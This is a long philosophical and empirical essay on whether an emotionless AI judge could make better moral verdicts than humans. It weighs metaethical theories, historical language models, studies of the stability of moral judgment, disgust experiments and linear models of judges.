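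Psychopathic offenders, like the brain-damaged patients, are imperfect examples of people without emotions. Their emotions are shallow rather than absent, and many of the offenders are impulsive. In Cima's study, 64% of the psychopathic offenders had a diagnosis of substance abuse, and they had less education than the healthy men. Nerantzi stresses how varied the group is. They have also spent their lives among people with normal feelings. The convict Jack Abbott, whom she quotes, wrote of emotions "that I know only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". If someone like Abbott can classify wrongs about as well as other people do, he may have learned how from what they say. He would then be quite a good example of a tracker, but his judgment would not be free of help from emotion.

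### Information in the record and information lost from it

For a tracker, the most important question is whether people record the information in their feelings. If enough people have written down what moved them about promises to the dead, a tracker trained on their words can give those considerations their proper weight, even if it has never felt an emotion.

Marta's own verdict is a case that favours the tracker. She only read about the man and the ashes, so whatever she noticed came from the text or from her own experience. The tracker has the same text. It might fail to pick out what matters, as Johnston would expect of an aspect-blind judge, but it could learn to do so from earlier readers' verdicts.

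If the record already contains the moral information that feelings carry, a tracker should judge as accurately as emotional readers given the same written account, even on stories that don't closely resemble any in its training. Telling the tracker how a reader felt should also not make its verdict more accurate. The brain-damaged patients partly fit this possibility, because they judged the easy cases normally using what they had already learned. Their different answers to the hard cases aren't clear evidence for or against it, because there is no agreed way to tell which answers were right.

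But feelings may also respond to things that nobody writes down. Suppose Marta's sister hears the story from the man himself. He says he was busy, but he says it too quickly, and she has the strong impression that he never intended to go to the lake. A transcript would record his words but not how quickly he said them, so a tracker that had only the transcript would miss this cue, however much text its developer had trained it on.

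This possibility predicts instead that people who were in the room should reach different verdicts from people who read the transcript, and should tend to differ in the same direction, even if they haven't spoken to one another. If only noise separated the witnesses from the readers, the differences would average out. More text wouldn't close the gap, though a video might, if the tracker could learn from faces and voices.

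Agreement among the witnesses wouldn't be enough to show that they were right, since the same prosecutor misled all the jurors in Greene's version of the trial. A better test would be to check the witnesses' impressions against facts that come out later. If the man turned out to have refused a free lift to the lake, the sister's feeling would have been informative. If he had twice tried to go, she may have been reacting to his nerves. Even if her feelings were informative on the whole, her verdicts would be more accurate than the tracker's only if the information they gave her outweighed the noise they added.

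Feelings can also lead people to a moral conclusion before it appears in most written verdicts. Railton suggests that many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage because they came to feel connected with gay relatives, friends and colleagues who had previously kept their sexuality secret. Greene finds this very plausible. A tracker trained on what most Americans had written before then would have kept giving the old verdict. If the change was an improvement, people's feelings had made them aware of something that most of the written verdicts didn't reflect. In that case, a tracker could have caught up by training on later verdicts, but it would have been less accurate than those people until then.

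Researchers could directly test what the kidney software's descriptions of patients leave out. The software receives only a list of features, whereas a surgeon has met the patients and may feel that one of them won't take the drugs that prevent rejection. Researchers could ask surgeons to record such feelings before each transplant and then check which patients took their drugs. If the feelings predicted this better than the list did, the list would be missing something that most people think should count. If they mainly reflected which patients the surgeon liked, it would be right to leave them out of the software.

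## What "better than humans" means on each view

The claim that a judge without emotions is better than human judges means different things under different theories of morality, because the theories disagree about the standard for a correct verdict. Surgeons who predict that a patient won't take his drugs can find out within months whether they were right, but researchers would need to settle on a standard before they could check a moral verdict.

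What "better than humans" means also depends on which humans are being compared. A tracker might judge better than everyone now alive but no better than *humanity at its best*, meaning people who know all the relevant non-moral facts, have vividly imagined everyone's position and make no reasoning errors.

### Realists, constructivists, expressivists and relativists

For a mind-independent realist, whether breaking the promise was wrong doesn't depend on what anyone feels about it. People could know every non-moral fact, reason flawlessly and still start from a false moral premise, so a tracker could in principle judge better than humanity at its best. It would be hard to show that it did, since nobody can compare its verdicts with the moral facts. A realist would have to rely on the tracker's arguments and on its record in cases she considers settled. Some realists identify moral facts with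 natural ones, which would make checking easier. Lu (2026) notes in *Meta-ethics and AI* that designers could then have a system track measurable signs of well-being, such as health, though it might miss part of what "good" means.

Constructivists also believe in moral truths, but they think these truths depend on a practical standpoint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, these truths hold because agents would agree to them under specified conditions of choice. In the Kantian version, obligations come from the nature of rational agency and bind every rational being, whatever it wants. A judge that tracked these truths by reasoning well could make better moral judgments than anyone alive, but it could only match people who never made mistakes in reasoning, because they would already have reached the right agreement.

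Sharon Street's version starts from what a particular person values. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition, on which something is a reason for a person to act if the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons. Marta would therefore be judged by her own outlook with the conflicts removed. A tracker might work out what that outlook implies before she does. Suppose it pointed out that her severity towards the man conflicts with something she cares about more. If she then changed her mind and didn't change it back, that would be evidence that the tracker had been right.

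Expressivists explain moral words by the attitudes people use them to express. For Simon Blackburn, someone who calls slavery wrong expresses disapproval of it. For Allan Gibbard, roughly, she expresses her acceptance of norms on which guilt and anger over it are warranted. Neither thinks slavery is wrong *because* people disapprove of it, so the ceiling argument doesn't apply directly. But they have to explain how Marta can wonder whether her own attitude is mistaken. Blackburn, who calls his project quasi-realism, tries to justify talk of moral error without assuming the realist's facts. On his account, a moral belief is mistaken if the believer would give it up after improving in some way, such as by gaining information or sympathy. Marta can then say that the tracker judges better than she does, meaning roughly that such improvements would lead her to accept its verdicts.

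Andy Egan's *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* finds a gap in this account. If Marta's belief would survive every change she counts as an improvement, she can't regard it as mistaken. Her neighbour's belief may be just as stable by his own standards, but she can still think he is wrong, because she may not accept his idea of an improvement. The theory seems to imply, for each of us, that other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality but we can't. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) replies that thinking about smugness as a vice can ease this worry. Humility gives Marta a reason to listen to a tracker that disagrees with her, but it doesn't explain what she would mean by saying that the tracker was right and that she, even at her best, would be wrong.

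Relativists hold that the truth of a moral claim varies with a person's or a culture's standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gilbert Harman's version, on which an act is wrong-for-Marta if and only if she accepts a standard that prohibits it. People often misapply their own standards, for instance by making exceptions for friends, so a tracker could apply a code better than anyone who lives by it. It couldn't improve on the code, because relativism has no further standard for ranking codes.

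An error theorist thinks that nothing is objectively right or wrong, and that moral claims are false because they assume otherwise. She could call a judge without emotions more useful than human judges, but not more accurate about right and wrong.

With the sentimentalist theories added, the possibilities are:

| Theory | What makes a verdict correct | Could a tracker do better than everyone alive? | Could it do better than humanity at its best? | What would count as evidence |
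|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind-independent realism | Moral facts that hold whatever anyone feels | Yes | Yes | Good arguments from secure premises, and a good record in settled cases |
| Kantian constructivism | What rational agents would agree to | Yes | No, only as well | Reasoning that survives checking step by step |
| Street's constructivism | What survives scrutiny by a person's other judgments | Yes, about each person's outlook | No | People who see a conflict change their minds and don't change back |
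| Expressivism | A moral question, which the theory leaves to moral argument | Yes | Yes, except for the speaker at her own best | Changes that the speaker counts as improvements bring her round |
| Relativism | The code of a person or group | Yes, in applying the code | No | The verdict follows from the code and the facts |
| Sentimentalism: present sentiments (Prinz) | A person's lasting sentiments | Yes, about each person's sentiments | No | A match with what the person feels over many occasions |
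| Sentimentalism: ideal conditions (Lewis) | What people would feel in ideal conditions | Yes | No | People come to agree as they approach those conditions |
| Sentimentalism: ideal conditions, tied to us | What we, with our present dispositions, would feel in ideal conditions | Yes, including people whose sentiments later change | No | The same test, but only on people with our dispositions |
| Sentimentalism: response-enabled wrongness | Having the features that our sentiments lead us to group together as wrong | Yes | No | A match with how calm, informed people classify new cases |
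| Sentimentalism: merited responses (McDowell) | Which responses an act merits | Yes | Yes, if merit goes beyond what anyone would feel | Reasons to think the act is as the emotion presents it |

All of these theories allow that a tracker could judge better than everyone alive, and according to most of them it could do so just by knowing more about the facts or about people. They disagree about whether it could judge better than humanity at its best. This disagreement matters most when nearly everyone around the tracker makes the same mistake.

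### A society that approves of slavery

Suppose 97% of the free adults in a society think it is all right to buy and own people. Developers there train an affect-free tracker on these adults' verdicts. They don't ask the slaves, whom the society doesn't count as members. When a user describes a farmer who buys a ten-year-old to work in his fields, the tracker outputs "perfectly all right".

On relativism, this verdict is correct for that society if its code permits slavery. On Prinz's theory, it is also correct for each person who has no lasting sentiment against slavery. The tracker might even judge some cases better than its trainers. Suppose a popular master promises a slave her freedom and then sells her, and the neighbours excuse him although their code forbids breaking such a promise. A tracker that output "wrong" would be applying the code better than they did. But if it condemned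 slavery itself, it would be mistaken about what is wrong for them. A relativist can soften this conclusion by counting the slaves as members of the society, since there may then be no shared code that permits slavery. She then needs a reason to count them that doesn't come from the slaveholders' code.

Nearly all realists think slavery is wrong, so on their view the tracker is mistaken. On Kantian constructivism, slavery is also wrong if rational agents would reject a principle that lets some people own others. On McDowell's view, the tracker is mistaken if slavery merits outrage whether or not anyone feels it. Expressivism itself doesn't settle whether slavery is wrong, but an expressivist who disapproves of slavery will say the tracker is mistaken, and would still be mistaken even if she had grown up in a society that accepted slavery and approved of it herself.

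For Lewis, the answer depends on what the free adults would feel in ideal conditions. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau worries that ideal observers, if described without moral terms, might approve of atrocities such as ethnic cleansing, though he admits that no conclusive argument shows this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, in the spirit of Hume, that if our firmest moral convictions come from taking up an impartial point of view, people who succeed in taking it up are unlikely to reject them. A slaveholder could say the same about his own firm convictions. The reply works against him only if his approval of slavery comes from something other than impartiality, which it probably does, since he profits from it.

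If the outcome depends on the feelings people start with, the theorist can start from ours, which include a strong desire not to be at the mercy of other people's good will. The tracker is then wrong if people with our dispositions would condemn slavery in ideal conditions. The tracker is also wrong on the response-enabled view if slavery has the features that lead us to group acts together as wrong.

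On Street's theory, whether a slaveholder's judgment is mistaken depends on his own reasons for it. If a farmer thinks he may buy children only because he believes that slaves can't look after themselves, his judgment fails once he learns that they can. But if he would still approve after any such discovery, then on this theory he has no reason to stop.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that AI should follow what people aspire to on reflection, not their aggregated preferences. Developers could try this by asking people to think carefully before giving a verdict. If those people accepted slavery, this would help only if reflection turned them against it.

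Researchers have built trackers of past societies by training language models only on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on writing from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small model continued with the stock antisemitic figure of a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one wrote in the style of a demographic report and made up contradictory numbers. A neutral opening produced a birth notice, so these samples show only that prejudice can surface when the prompt raises the topic. *Wieszcz-XIX* treats the output as evidence that the model has learned its material without sanitising it. If the standard is matching the period's writing, the prejudice counts in the model's favour.

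The largest such model in English may be talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 240 people interact with either talkie or a current model and predict which situations it would call good or bad. People tend to think past societies were more moral than ours, and talkie weakened this belief more than the current model did. A relativist could accept the result, since she expects people to judge the past by their own standards. Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model can't establish what people at the time believed, and that archives preserve only a selection of what people wrote. A tracker of a slave society would have much the same problem if it learned from books, because slaves had little chance to publish any.

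### What a realist's tracker could learn from us

The tracker has the most room to improve on people if realism is true, but it is also hard to see how it could. It is trained to match what people say. If moral facts don't depend on human responses, it is unclear why learning to match those responses would give it any information about the facts.

A result from information theory makes the problem more precise. Let M be the moral status of the acts in some set of cases, V everything people have said about those cases, and T the tracker's verdicts. If M can influence T only through V, then

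I(M; T) ≤ I(M; V)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. In other words, the tracker's verdicts can't carry more information about right and wrong than the whole human record does. They could still be better than any one person's verdicts, because no one person has the whole record. But if the free adults would approve of slavery whether or not it was wrong, their verdicts on slavery carry no information about its wrongness, and more of them won't help.

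People have a version of this problem too. J. L. Mackie objected that knowing objective moral facts would require a special faculty unlike our other ways of knowing things. If a realist answers that we perceive moral facts through emotion, a tracker without emotions would have to depend on our reports. If she answers that we know them by reasoning, the tracker may be able to reason too, in which case V would not be its only source.

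Reasoning from principles is probably her best answer. The free adults agree that it is wrong to kidnap a free child and force him to work, but they make an exception for slaves because they think slaves are naturally unfit for freedom. A tracker that had read medical records and accounts of escaped slaves running farms could conclude that this belief is false and the exception baseless. It would then have condemned slavery by combining the society's own principle with facts, even though nearly all the verdicts in its training approved of slavery.

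However, the argument only shows that the free adults can't keep all their beliefs. A determined slaveholder could keep slavery and give up the principle by allowing people to buy poor free children as well. To rule this out, the tracker needs a reason to trust the principle more than the practice. The realist may say that anyone who understands the principle can see that it is true. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025) leaves open the possibility that moral knowledge can develop without felt experience. But a critic could reply that someone who has never felt pain or fear can't fully understand what is bad about forced labour. The realist can't dismiss this just by pointing out that the tracker uses the words correctly.

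Lu cites AlphaGo, a program that first learned with the help of human games, and its successors, which played against themselves and found strategies that professionals now study. Lu uses the comparison to argue that a system's moral outlook could one day be its own and not merely its makers'. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can discover that a move every expert recommends is bad. The tracker has no such test, because no universally accepted rule determines who has won a moral argument.

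The realist's other answer is that the tracker can correct errors we already know how to recognise. Lu suggests that a superintelligent system could use data from moral psychology to remove the effects of, for example, how someone words a question or a preference for the status quo. In the slave society, self-interest is an obvious error to correct. Suppose that approval rises with the share of people's income that comes from slavery:

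approval (%) = 95 + 0.04 × share of income (%)

Approval of slavery is 99% among free adults who live entirely off it and 95% among those who earn nothing from it. A tracker can correct for this difference by setting the share of income that comes from slavery to 0, but approval is still 95% because the correction removes only the part of the error that varies with that share. If all free adults have learned the same contempt for slaves, comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

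A tracker would do better if it corrected for ignorance. Slaves know what slavery is like, but the developers never asked them. If the free adults already accept that serious suffering counts against a practice, the slaves' testimony gives the tracker a strong reason to depart from the majority, because it adds information that the original verdicts lacked. Using this testimony requires no controversial theory of morality, but it does require the premise that a slave's suffering counts as much as a free person's, which many slaveholders would reject.

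Alternatively, a tracker could learn how moral views tend to change. *ProgressGym* (2024), an experimental framework, uses nine centuries of text and 18 historical language models to set tasks that include anticipating moral progress. A tracker that did well at this might have told slaveholders what their great-grandchildren would think of slavery. A realist would count that as knowledge of right and wrong only if the great-grandchildren's views were closer to the truth. Views can also change for the worse, and a method that predicted both kinds of change equally well wouldn't show which changes were improvements.

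Developers could test all these methods on the past. They would train a model only on text from before opposition to slavery was common, apply a method, and see whether the model came to condemn slavery. Existing models aren't suitable. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the model in *A Language Model from 1913* on text from 1700 to 1913, most of it from the nineteenth century, when many writers were attacking slavery. Later knowledge can also affect a model's answers. The training text for another model, talkie, was supposed to end in 1930, but talkie can give some details of the Second World War. Levine and colleagues also used Claude, a modern model, to rate talkie's answers during further training. If talkie condemned a practice that most people accepted in 1930, it might have picked up that verdict from Claude. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by building their model's training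 answers from words in the old documents, though Claude wrote some of the questions.

If a well-isolated model condemned slavery, a realist would have some evidence that the model's method can find moral errors its trainers all share. The evidence would be stronger if the developers had fixed the method in advance, since anyone who tries enough methods will find one that gives the answer they already believe. The result wouldn't show that realism is true, though. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* points out that a realist could interpret the moral patterns an AI finds as objective facts, a quasi-realist as projections of our attitudes, and a constructivist as conditions of rational moral discussion.

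## How unstable human moral judgment is, and how much of that is due to emotion

If Marta condemns the man one Monday and excuses him the next, having learned nothing new, her verdicts are noisy, whichever is right. Someone who wants to replace human judges because emotion makes their verdicts noisy has to show that people's verdicts vary a good deal and that emotion causes much of the variation.

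### The same dilemmas a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren describes a study in which he and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked people about the same six dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save five people by causing one person's death. Participants, nearly all British, answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds to make the stories harder to recognise.

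Among the 288 people in the first comparison, the test-retest reliability, which is the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions, was 0.66. If each rating is the sum of a lasting opinion and an unrelated error of the moment, then

reliability = variance of lasting opinions / (variance of lasting opinions + variance of momentary errors)

On that assumption, momentary errors account for 34% of the variance in people's ratings of a dilemma. On the average dilemma, 49% of participants changed their rating, typically by about two points. For 14%, the rating crossed the midpoint, reversing their verdict on whether the agent should act. But almost half of the participants didn't reverse their verdict on any dilemma.

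Dilemmas are meant to be hard, so they might exaggerate how unstable people are. However, earlier studies of other moral questionnaires found reliabilities from 0.44 to 0.82, which puts 0.66 near the middle.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign that the changed answers were reasoned changes of mind rather than noise. A considered change of mind should last, but people who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse again by the third. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking were weak predictors of who would change their answers. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. Careless answers could explain some of the rest, since people may think less carefully about an imaginary dilemma than about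 a real decision.

### Ten sessions of choosing who gets a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, studied the kind of choice that kidney-allocation software would learn from. They asked online participants to complete ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of patients and chose who in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. In the larger of the two experiments, these six pairs appeared twice per session, and 52 people gave enough answers for the analysis.

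Three of the repeated pairs were easy. In one, both patients would gain ten years of life, but the second had waited seven years rather than one, had a healthier weight, and would be able to work more. The other three were hard. In one of these, the first patient would gain 25 years and had waited five, while the second would gain 20 and had waited seven. People made their usual choice about 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the hard ones. Only five of the 52 people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

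These percentages make people look steadier than they are. Someone who picks the same patient 17 times out of 20 has a stability of 85%, but two of her 20 answers drawn at random will differ 27% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for three causes of instability, including inattention and difficulty comparing many features at once. Leaving out the quick answers, which should have been the unstable ones if people were inattentive, didn't make the rest more stable. On the hard pairs, people also took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. People were 99% stable on an easy pair that differed in all five features, although pairs with more differences should have been less stable if people were struggling to compare too many features. With only six repeated pairs, this is a weak test.

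The evidence was better for close calls. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and added the weights up to give every patient a score. Their model assumes that

log(P(A) / P(B)) = score of A − score of B

where P(A) is the probability of choosing patient A. If the scores are equal, the choice is a coin toss. A difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring patient an 88% chance, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. On the hard pairs, participants were indeed more consistent when their scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Some of that correlation may be built in, because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a participant's choices, including the repeated ones. But the slow answers also suggest that people were torn, and the pairs on which participants disagreed with one another were the ones on which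 they contradicted themselves.

A close call can't be the whole explanation, though. Someone who applied exactly the same weights every time would always pick the same patient, however narrow the margin. Something that affects the choice must vary from day to day, and it could be the person's mood, the order of the features on the screen or which feature they notice first.

The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. But even when an imaginary person always followed the same rule, models trained on that person's choices agreed on only 89% of pairs. So more than half of the apparent disagreement between a person's sessions may come from the modelling.

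### Wording and order

A *framing effect* occurs when the way a case is presented changes people's verdicts, even though it makes no moral difference. In the best-known example, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. When the researchers wrote that one programme would "save 200", 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble on saving everyone. When they wrote that 400 people "will die" under the same programme, only 22% preferred it.

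*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this type, with almost 50,000 participants. In studies that gave the two wordings to different people, the groups' average ratings differed by 0.50 standard deviations. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this reduced the difference to 0.22. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read about lives saved would then favour the safe option more than a random reader of the other version 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

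Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even a high level of academic expertise did not appear to reduce the effects of framing or order on philosophers' judgments about the types of case they tested.

Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that effects like these make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2014) replies in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that he must show that framing is likely to decide people's intuitions, not just that it affects them. In one of her examples, participants read two versions of a story in which a man selling his car lies to the buyer about a defect. The buyer is a stranger in one version and a friend in the other. When the stranger version came first, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order decided the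 verdict for 22% of people and made no difference to the other 78%.

Demaree-Cotton estimates that framing leaves about 80% of verdicts unaffected, averaging over the studies that found an effect. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief isn't justified if its chance of error is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is probably good enough for a belief we are prepared to revise, and she expects framing to matter less in everyday cases where people have firm opinions. Judgments about easy kidney pairs were almost perfectly stable, which fits that expectation.

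McDonald and colleagues object that Demaree-Cotton's calculation hides differences between people. Suppose 30% of people would call the lie to the friend worse only if they read about the stranger first, and 8% would do so only in the other order. Comparing groups that read the cases in opposite orders gives the difference between these shares, 22 points, but the share of people whose verdicts depend on the order is their sum, 38%. Demaree-Cotton's 22% is therefore the minimum share of people whose verdicts depend on the order.

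To avoid this problem, researchers can give both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021) and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. But some people reverse their verdicts even when the presentation stays the same, as 14% did on the average dilemma in the retest study, so some of the reversals found with this design may not be due to the wording.

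Demaree-Cotton also worries that her figure may be too low outside the laboratory, where several influences may act on a verdict at once. If three of them each had an independent 20% chance of deciding the verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. She points out that nobody had yet studied how such influences combine.

McDonald and colleagues also included many studies that Demaree-Cotton would leave out. Nearly half of their results came from the original disease problem, which asks people which programme they favour. She doesn't count choosing a course of action as judging whether it is right. The effect in the other studies was only a little smaller, at 0.46 before any correction. Framing probably changes many moral verdicts, but on most questions most people would give the same verdict under either framing.

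### Experiments that induce disgust

None of these studies shows that emotion is responsible. Brain scans can show that emotional regions are active while people judge, but the feeling might be a result of the judgment. To find out whether it is a cause, researchers need to change what people feel without changing what they believe about the case. This is difficult with anger, because someone who is angry at a thief usually also thinks the theft was unjustified. Disgust is more useful, because a bad smell can produce it without giving people any information about whether bribery, for example, is wrong. Psychologists call a feeling *incidental* if its source has nothing to do with the act a person is judging.

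Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust whenever they read a certain word. When that word appeared in a story about bribery, the average rating of how wrong the bribery was rose from 79 to 91 out of 100. Simone Schnall and her colleagues seated people at a dirty desk, exposed them to a foul smell or showed them a revolting film clip. Other researchers gave people a bitter drink. In all these early experiments, disgust seemed to make some moral judgments harsher, and many psychologists and philosophers took this as support for sentimentalism.

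May (2018) finds in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* that the evidence for disgust's influence on moral judgment is much weaker than it looked. Wheatley and Haidt used only people who were easy to hypnotise, and Schnall's team found the effect mainly in people who paid close attention to their own bodies. Disgust influenced the ratings of only a minority of the stories, and even then it rarely changed a verdict. For example, people thought bribery was wrong whether or not they felt disgusted.

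Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, gathered all the experiments they could find, including unpublished ones. Across 50 results, the average effect of disgust on moral judgment was d = 0.11, and it was largest when researchers induced disgust with tastes or smells. The unpublished experiments showed no effect. Correcting for publication bias reduced the estimate to −0.01. They regard 0.11 as an upper limit because many of the experiments changed something else along with disgust.

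Two later experiments, with 87 and 510 participants, tested the stronger claim that disgust can make a neutral act seem wrong. Disgust had no such effect in either experiment, and in the larger one it also didn't make wrong acts seem worse. The statistical analysis favoured the hypothesis that incidental disgust has no effect.

Researchers have studied other incidental emotions much less. Angelika Seidel and Jesse Prinz played people irritating noise to make them angry and uplifting music to make them happy. The noise made people slightly harsher about some wrongs, and the music made them slightly more willing to praise. May points out that these few studies came from one laboratory and that an irritating noise might simply distract people from the details of a story.

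A 2018 review of research on disgust, anger, sympathy and guilt similarly found that emotions often accompany moral judgments, but found little evidence that they directly cause or constitute those judgments. People reliably felt an emotion only when judging conduct that affected their own welfare or that of someone they valued. If that is right, many readers of the story about the ashes would condemn the man without feeling a pang like Marta's.

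### How much noise an emotionless judge would avoid

The two sets of results allow a rough estimate of how much instability incidental disgust could explain. If people felt disgusted on half of the occasions when they judged, the share of the variance in their ratings that came from disgust would be

d² / (d² + 4)

With d = 0.11, disgust explains 0.3% of the variance in judgments, while momentary errors made up 34% in the retest study. Disgust would then account for less than a hundredth of the noise, and even ten independent moods with effects of that size would account for less than a tenth. The calculation combines studies with different stories and scales, and real rage may be far stronger than anything a laboratory can produce. But incidental emotion would have to be much more powerful than the experiments suggest to be the main source of noise.

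The main sources of this instability remain uncertain. Order and wording matter in general, but they can't explain the changes in the retest study, because each participant read the dilemmas in the same order and, apart from the names, in the same words in the first two rounds. The kidney study offered little support for inattention as a cause and more for close calls. Emotion could matter in close calls, because a very small influence can reverse an almost evenly balanced verdict. In some of the experiments with noise and music, the average rating moved from about the midpoint to just past it. A judge without emotions would avoid that influence, but tiredness or the order of a list might still change the decision.

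A debunker who blames emotion for the inconsistency of human judgment is therefore probably wrong. Greene's argument is different, because the emotional alarm he describes would lead people to make the same error each time, and asking them the same question twice can't reveal that.

The framing studies even suggest that a strong emotional response may make a verdict more stable. Demaree-Cotton lists two experiments that varied the order of trolley cases. In the first, 94% of people found it acceptable to divert the trolley in one order and 78% in the other, while 46% and 48% found it acceptable to push the stranger. In the second, 32% or 68% thought it wrong to divert the trolley, depending on the order, and 76% or 80% thought it wrong to push. The second experiment had only 25 people per order, and the two cases differ in more than the emotion they arouse. Still, if emotion were the main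 source of instability, we would expect order to affect verdicts more in the pushing case, which arouses more emotion, and it affected them less.

### Feelings behind stable verdicts

The disgust experiments test the effect of feelings that have nothing to do with the act being judged. Marta's pang was about the promise itself, and an experiment with a dirty desk can't show whether that kind of feeling affects her verdict. It also can't show how years of such feelings might have shaped her opinion of people who break promises.

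Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from more than 72,000 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily people feel disgust and how severely they make moral judgments. On a simple reading, differences in sensitivity to disgust are associated with about 5% of the variance in severity. Perhaps feeling disgusted more often leads people to condemn more. But Landy and Goodwin point out that people who judge severely may pay more attention to unwashed neighbours and dog mess, and so feel disgust more often. Political conservatism could also explain the correlation, since it is associated with both greater sensitivity to disgust and, at least in some conditions, more punitive views.

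May accepts that feelings probably matter in childhood. Children have to start learning about right and wrong before they can reason well, and far more happens around them than they can attend to. An emotional response to another child's tears directs their attention to something that matters. On his account, an adult may no longer need the feeling to make moral judgments, just as someone can keep speaking a language without the teacher who taught it to her.

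An influence of this kind would shape people's lasting opinions, so it wouldn't show up as a change from one week to the next. To detect it, researchers would have to measure how strongly children respond to other people's distress, then follow them into adulthood to see which moral views they hold.

The effect of passing moods would be easier to test. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest recording people's circumstances each time they judge and checking whether these predict changes in their verdicts. If Marta rated the ashes once a week for a year and noted how she had slept and how she felt, researchers could check whether her severity rose and fell with her mood. With a few hundred such records, they could estimate how much of the 34% comes from emotion.

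## Removing noise by modelling and averaging judges

Researchers can remove noise from people's judgments without knowing whether moods, tiredness or something else caused it. They can average many judgments of the same case, or work out the rule a person seems to follow and apply it without the person. Both methods are forms of *denoising*, and either can produce more accurate verdicts than the original judgments, even if nobody supplies a correct answer.

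### Copies of clinical psychologists

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed 29 clinical psychologists' judgments of 861 psychiatric patients, whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. The psychologists used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to rate each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

Goldberg built a linear model of each psychologist. The model multiplied each of the 11 scores by a weight and added up the results. He chose the weights so that these sums came as close as possible to the psychologist's ratings. He used the diagnoses only afterwards, to check the accuracy of both the psychologist and the model. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they copied.

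The improvement was small. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models. But when Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the remaining patients, they still beat the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

Goldberg thinks the formula does better because it always gives the same output for identical patients, whereas boredom, fatigue, illness and distractions lead a psychologist to rate them differently. These random errors can only make the ratings less accurate. The formula is about as simple as an affect-free tracker can be, but its success doesn't show that feelings caused the psychologists' errors, because any other source of inconsistency would have given it the same advantage.

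Judgment researchers call this method *bootstrapping*. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from predicting share prices and hail to judging how severe a patient's heart failure was. The models did better than the people in 42 of the tasks. On average, the models' correlation with the correct answer was 0.07 higher.

It is less clear what the models had copied. Goldberg thought they kept a psychologist's real expertise and dropped the inconsistency. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a test of this idea. He and a colleague replaced the judges' weights with random ones and fixed only their direction, so that a score that was a sign of psychosis always counted towards it. They also tried giving every feature the same weight. These are the average correlations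 with the correct answer in five tasks:

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Predicting students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting teachers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
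| Estimating the values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better than both in every task. This suggests that much of the gain comes from applying any sensible rule consistently. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In one study he cites, doctors noted features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they noted did.

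If feelings mainly help people notice what matters, a model of a judge still relies on human feelings, because someone has to choose its features. People with feelings would choose the features for the kidney software, for example, even though the software itself might feel nothing.

### The lens model equation

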